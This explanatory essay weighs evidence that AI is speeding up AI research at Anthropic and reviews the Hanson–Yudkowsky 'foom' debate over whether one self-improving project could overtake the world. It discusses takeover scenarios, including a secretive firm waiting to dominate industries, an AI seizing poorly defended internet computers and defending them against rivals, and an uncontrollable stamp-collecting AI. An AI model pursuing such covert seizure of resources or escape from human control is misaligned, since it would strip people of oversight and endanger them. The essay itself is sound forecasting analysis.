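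Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's number. But people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and Cotra assumes the strength of diminishing returns rather than measuring it, so the agreement gives her assumptions only modest support. If they are right, AI research already has strongly diminishing returns to labour in the short run, with ten times the labour producing about twice the progress.

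Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them more computers for experiments, and he calculates that AI's share falls below 50% once this is included. With the formula he uses, making software progress 2.5 times faster takes 5.3 times the labour if the number of computers is fixed, but only 2.5 times if it grows in proportion to the labour. METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve this, because computers used for experiments are a separate input. If Tadepalli is right, the past year is weaker evidence of how much software could improve itself on fixed hardware.

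There may also be a simpler explanation. A pseudonymous writer, commenting on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment, notes that OpenAI's models went through a similar change in 2024, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled. Around that time, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused the change. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, so its speed-up might be the same one happening later.

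Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first half of this. Three of the four measures it examined show acceleration, and reasoning models improve about two to three times as fast as others. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but that AI accounts for most of the acceleration now. nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's progress as roughly linear on either side of the break. If AIs were already compounding their own gains, the line should keep getting steeper, though a year of noisy data is too short to rule that out.

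It may be too early to see compounding. The model assumes that AIs do all the research, but Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still set the overall direction. Research can speed up because AIs are taking over more tasks, even if r is below 1, so a further acceleration next year would not be enough to show that r is above 1. Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year depends on the gains compounding.

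*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This conclusion deserves some weight because METR saw far more than any other outside group has, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks, which anyone would need to estimate r.

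## How the argument relates to the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Even if AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, Anthropic won't necessarily leave everyone else behind. Hanson and Yudkowsky's long debate was mainly about whether one project could do that. It began in late 2008 as a series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the same themes in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, in June 2011. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the posts and a transcript as a book in 2013.

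Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about "foom", a takeoff so sudden and local that one AI project overtakes the rest of the world. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written about 15 years after the debate began, reviews both men's predictions and quotes Yudkowsky's description of foom. He meant a takeoff over weeks or hours that would leave the AI so much smarter than anything else around that it could quickly produce technology that people would need decades to develop.

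For this to happen, self-improvement has to accelerate, and the gains have to stay with one project. It is also much more likely if ability comes mainly from a few design insights, which a single project might find, rather than from a large amount of accumulated knowledge. Computerphile mentions only self-improvement in its description of the Miles video. Miles knew Yudkowsky's writings, but that doesn't show that he took the argument from this debate, and Good had published a version of the argument half a century earlier.

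### Does self-improvement accelerate?

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this less than you might expect. Hanson's opening post (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky) starts by noting that people use tools to improve other tools. If type A tools help people improve type B tools, and vice versa, both can get better together, especially when the cycle is short. Hanson calls this a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms run out quickly, and he thinks no more than three in human history have lasted long enough, and had enough impact, to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

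Hanson does expect another economic transition. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later restatement of his position, in which the world economy probably enters a transition sometime in the next few centuries. The transition lasts about a decade, and afterwards the economy may double every few months or faster. It now doubles about every fifteen years, growing 4.7% a year. An economy that doubled every three months would grow sixteenfold in a year. So Hanson accepts that growth could accelerate enormously, but he expects this to happen across the whole economy.

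Yudkowsky put more weight on what he called recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world when other attempts to build self-improving tools did not. His example of the compiler that speeds itself up only once illustrates a similar point. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea, and replied that he didn't see why AIs would build on their earlier successes any more than human teams with good tools do.

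The economist Bryan Caplan raised a more basic doubt on Econlib in 2013. He wrote that even very intelligent people who devote their lives to studying intelligence don't seem to get more intelligent, and that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. A reader pointed out that people have no good way to modify their own brains, whereas an AI might have access to its source code. Caplan is probably right that an AI's self-improvement would level off, though possibly far above human ability.

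The central step in the Miles video is compatible with both sides of the debate. An AI better than people at designing AI would have the recursivity Yudkowsky cared about, and in Hanson's terms it would be an exceptionally good tool for making tools. Hanson could accept that step and still deny that a foom would follow.

AI researchers still disagree about when such an acceleration might happen. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about the chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that even a chance of about 20% is high enough for society to need a plan.

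### Can one project overtake everyone else?

To show how much a foom would require, Hanson imagined a venture capitalist reading the business plan of an invented company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that could improve each other, and it intends to spend millions on their rapid mutual improvement. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements for its own staff, who will use them to make still better tools. It will wait until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, and only then emerge to "take over the world". Even a tiny chance of such large gains might justify investing, so Hanson asked what would convince anyone that UberTool had that chance.

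The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and then led a skilled team that tried to do it. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most people had heard of them. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do better.

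Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need something on the scale of the invention of animal brains or human brains, and that even farming was too low a standard. This is a reasonable reply to the Engelbart example, because an AI that designs AI can improve the designer, while better software left Engelbart's engineers with the same brains. But the reply only explains why an AI project might accelerate more than Engelbart's did. If several projects have such an AI, they could all accelerate together.

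Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The lead tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, if earlier wins help with later ones, or if someone can easily seize a valuable resource and defend it. Leaks of information, shared standards and firms' need for each other's products make it smaller. Early life left no trace of any rival form, while farming and industry spread much more evenly, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily by then. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added some of his own. For example, an AI that seized the poorly defended computers on the internet might then defend them against other AIs.

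A lot therefore depended on whether AI projects could use each other's work, and Yudkowsky thought they mostly couldn't. In 2008 the projects had very different designs, and he argued that even two AIs with the same design might form their own concepts of an apple and end up thinking in effectively different languages. Any improvement would then probably stay with the project that made it. Hanson replied that most new technologies begin in many forms and then converge, and gave steam-powered cars as an example of a form that people had abandoned.

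*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges Hanson the clear winner on this point. Most AI developers have settled on neural networks, and largely on one type, the transformer, so an improvement made for language can also help with speech or images. People can even combine two versions of the same image generator by averaging the numbers inside them, which would make little sense if the two versions encoded what they had learned in different ways.

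Hanson returned to the subject in 2014 on Overcoming Bias, after reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He found it plausible that machines would eventually be better than people at almost every mental task. But he couldn't accept that a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources might go, within weeks, from being weaker than one person to taking over the world. He argued that the project would have to be better at improving software than everyone else put together. If better software makes it easier to write more software, people outside the project benefit too, unless the project isolates itself. It would then lose the revenue that would help it grow. This last point looks weaker today, because AI companies can sell access to a model while keeping its inner workings secret.

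So far, no developer has publicly pulled far ahead of the others. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported on 23 October that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 highest, at 58 points, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 55. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each had 53. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI were also close. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on one index in November and was three points behind it on another.

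Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only a little further back. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the score of each leading open-weight model and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI used a different index and found an average gap of four months since January.

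These small gaps are roughly what you would expect if Hanson is right. But they are only gaps between public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. A real UberTool would keep its best tools to itself, so public scores can't rule one out.

A lag of three months can also turn into a very large difference in ability. Take the simple model in which AIs do all the research, with r = 2 and a first doubling that takes 12 months. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path three months behind:

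| Doublings the leader has completed | Research the leader's AIs can do, compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 times as much |
| 5 | 2 times as much |
| 10 | 11 times as much |

If r were 1, the leader's advantage would stay at 19%. So projects that accelerate together don't necessarily stay level, even if the time lag between them doesn't grow. Leaks would reduce the advantage, because the rival could copy the leader's ideas instead of rediscovering them. Even an elevenfold lead over one rival is less than Hanson's argument requires, since the leader would have to outdo all its rivals combined.

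If the project that built the stamp collector in Miles's earlier video were far ahead of the others, perhaps nobody else could stop the machine. If many projects were at a similar level, some of them might be able to stop it, although their own AIs could be just as dangerous.

### A few insights or a large stock of knowledge?

Yudkowsky expected design to matter much more than hardware. He thought most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees were almost certainly algorithmic, and he guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. A project with one computer in a basement might then find better algorithms and go from human-level to far greater ability overnight.

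Hanson thinks "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, which people and computers do by combining many specialised modules. A system that is better across the board would need better versions of thousands of modules, and he thinks that would take far more innovation than a project like those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could produce. In nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. He compares believers in foom to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and involves iron and coal. That person might imagine a single blacksmith forging an industry, but industry needed thousands of inventions and thousands of people in different places.

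One Overcoming Bias reader objected that a single new idea can reorganise what already exists. Malcolm McLean, for example, changed world trade with the shipping container without inventing ships, trucks or ports. The example shows how much one idea can matter, but the container changed trade because so many other companies adopted it, which is closer to Hanson's account than to a foom.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Cyc, a huge database of facts about the world that people enter by hand. Its creator, Lenat, whose earlier program Eurisko had stalled, concluded that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson thought Cyc was promising and expected that serious AI projects would want to import its knowledge if Lenat was even roughly right. Yudkowsky thought it understood almost nothing about the real world. He suggested replacing all its English names with random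 symbols to see what it could still do, and thought it might check some simple logic but not much else. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, and today's leading AI systems don't need its database.

Hanson's argument about hardware held up better. He argued that AI succeeds when computers become cheap enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously. This is a fair description of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Its makers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the computing power used for training then doubled about every six months until 2020.

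Today's language models fit each view only in part. They contain a vast amount of knowledge, as Hanson would expect, but they learned most of it from text using a fairly simple general design, without anyone building thousands of separate modules. They also need far more computing power than Yudkowsky thought necessary. This makes a takeover from a basement much less likely, but a company that owns a large share of the world's AI chips could have an advantage that its rivals can't copy, even if they know all its ideas. Hanson's 2014 argument doesn't cover that case, because it is about a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources.

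The argument in the Miles video concerns a machine that designs AI better than people do. It could hold whether the machine finds one brilliant algorithm or makes thousands of small improvements faster than human engineers could.

### What came before any foom

Yudkowsky has since said that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own view was. He was surprised by how simple a system could be and still start to generalise, and by how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. He also concluded that AI could gain a lot of ability before recursive self-improvement began, and might stay for a while at a level well short of superintelligence.

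*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* is less favourable to Yudkowsky. It finds that Hanson's predictions were probably a little better overall, though a reader who weighed the topics differently could call it a tie or a clear win for Hanson. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky is mainly judging how fast AI improved, while the review gives more weight to whether developers could share their work and how much hardware they would need. On speed, Hanson's 2014 timeline, in which software might rival human abilities "in centuries", looks far too slow. Hanson didn't expect progress this fast, but it isn't a foom, because several companies share it.

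Hanson also thought that emulations, computer copies of scanned human brains, were slightly more likely to arrive before AI written by programmers. Hall criticised this in a 2016 comment on Muehlhauser's website, writing that Hanson was probably right about foom but had reached some very shaky conclusions on the way. AI has since advanced a great deal, while brain emulation has made little progress.

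In a later dialogue with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that Yudkowsky's early writings on recursive self-improvement relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction, optimisation applied to itself, and that Yudkowsky had paid too little attention to how such abstractions become messier in the real world. Ngo thought AI would probably make substantial progress before self-improvement drove a takeoff.

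Yudkowsky replied that the abstraction was fine, but that something else had happened first. He compared this to a company that prepares to serve a million users but fails because it can't hire enough programmers. The company's ideas about serving that many users may be correct, but they have nothing to do with why it failed. Similarly, researchers who get powerful AI by using 10,000 specialised chips have found a route that doesn't need recursive self-improvement, but they haven't refuted the idea. Yudkowsky admitted that he had focused on his strongest argument against Hanson and missed a more boring way Hanson's objections could fail.

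Ngo answered that Yudkowsky's argument had also relied on an unstated premise, that nothing else would make the abstraction much less relevant. If that premise was false, the argument was wrong as a forecast, even if it was sound about self-improvement itself. Yudkowsky accepted this and added that people should learn to state such premises explicitly.

Ngo's criticism mostly doesn't apply to the question in Computerphile's description, because the question is conditional and its answer doesn't depend on the better AI designer being the first powerful AI. The criticism does apply to anyone who uses the argument to predict the order of events, because ordinary research might produce very powerful AI before any machine becomes better than people at designing AI. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had never expected self-improvement to bring AI to human-level generality, only to take it much further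 afterwards. He still believes that a sufficiently smart AI will foom if people lose control of it.
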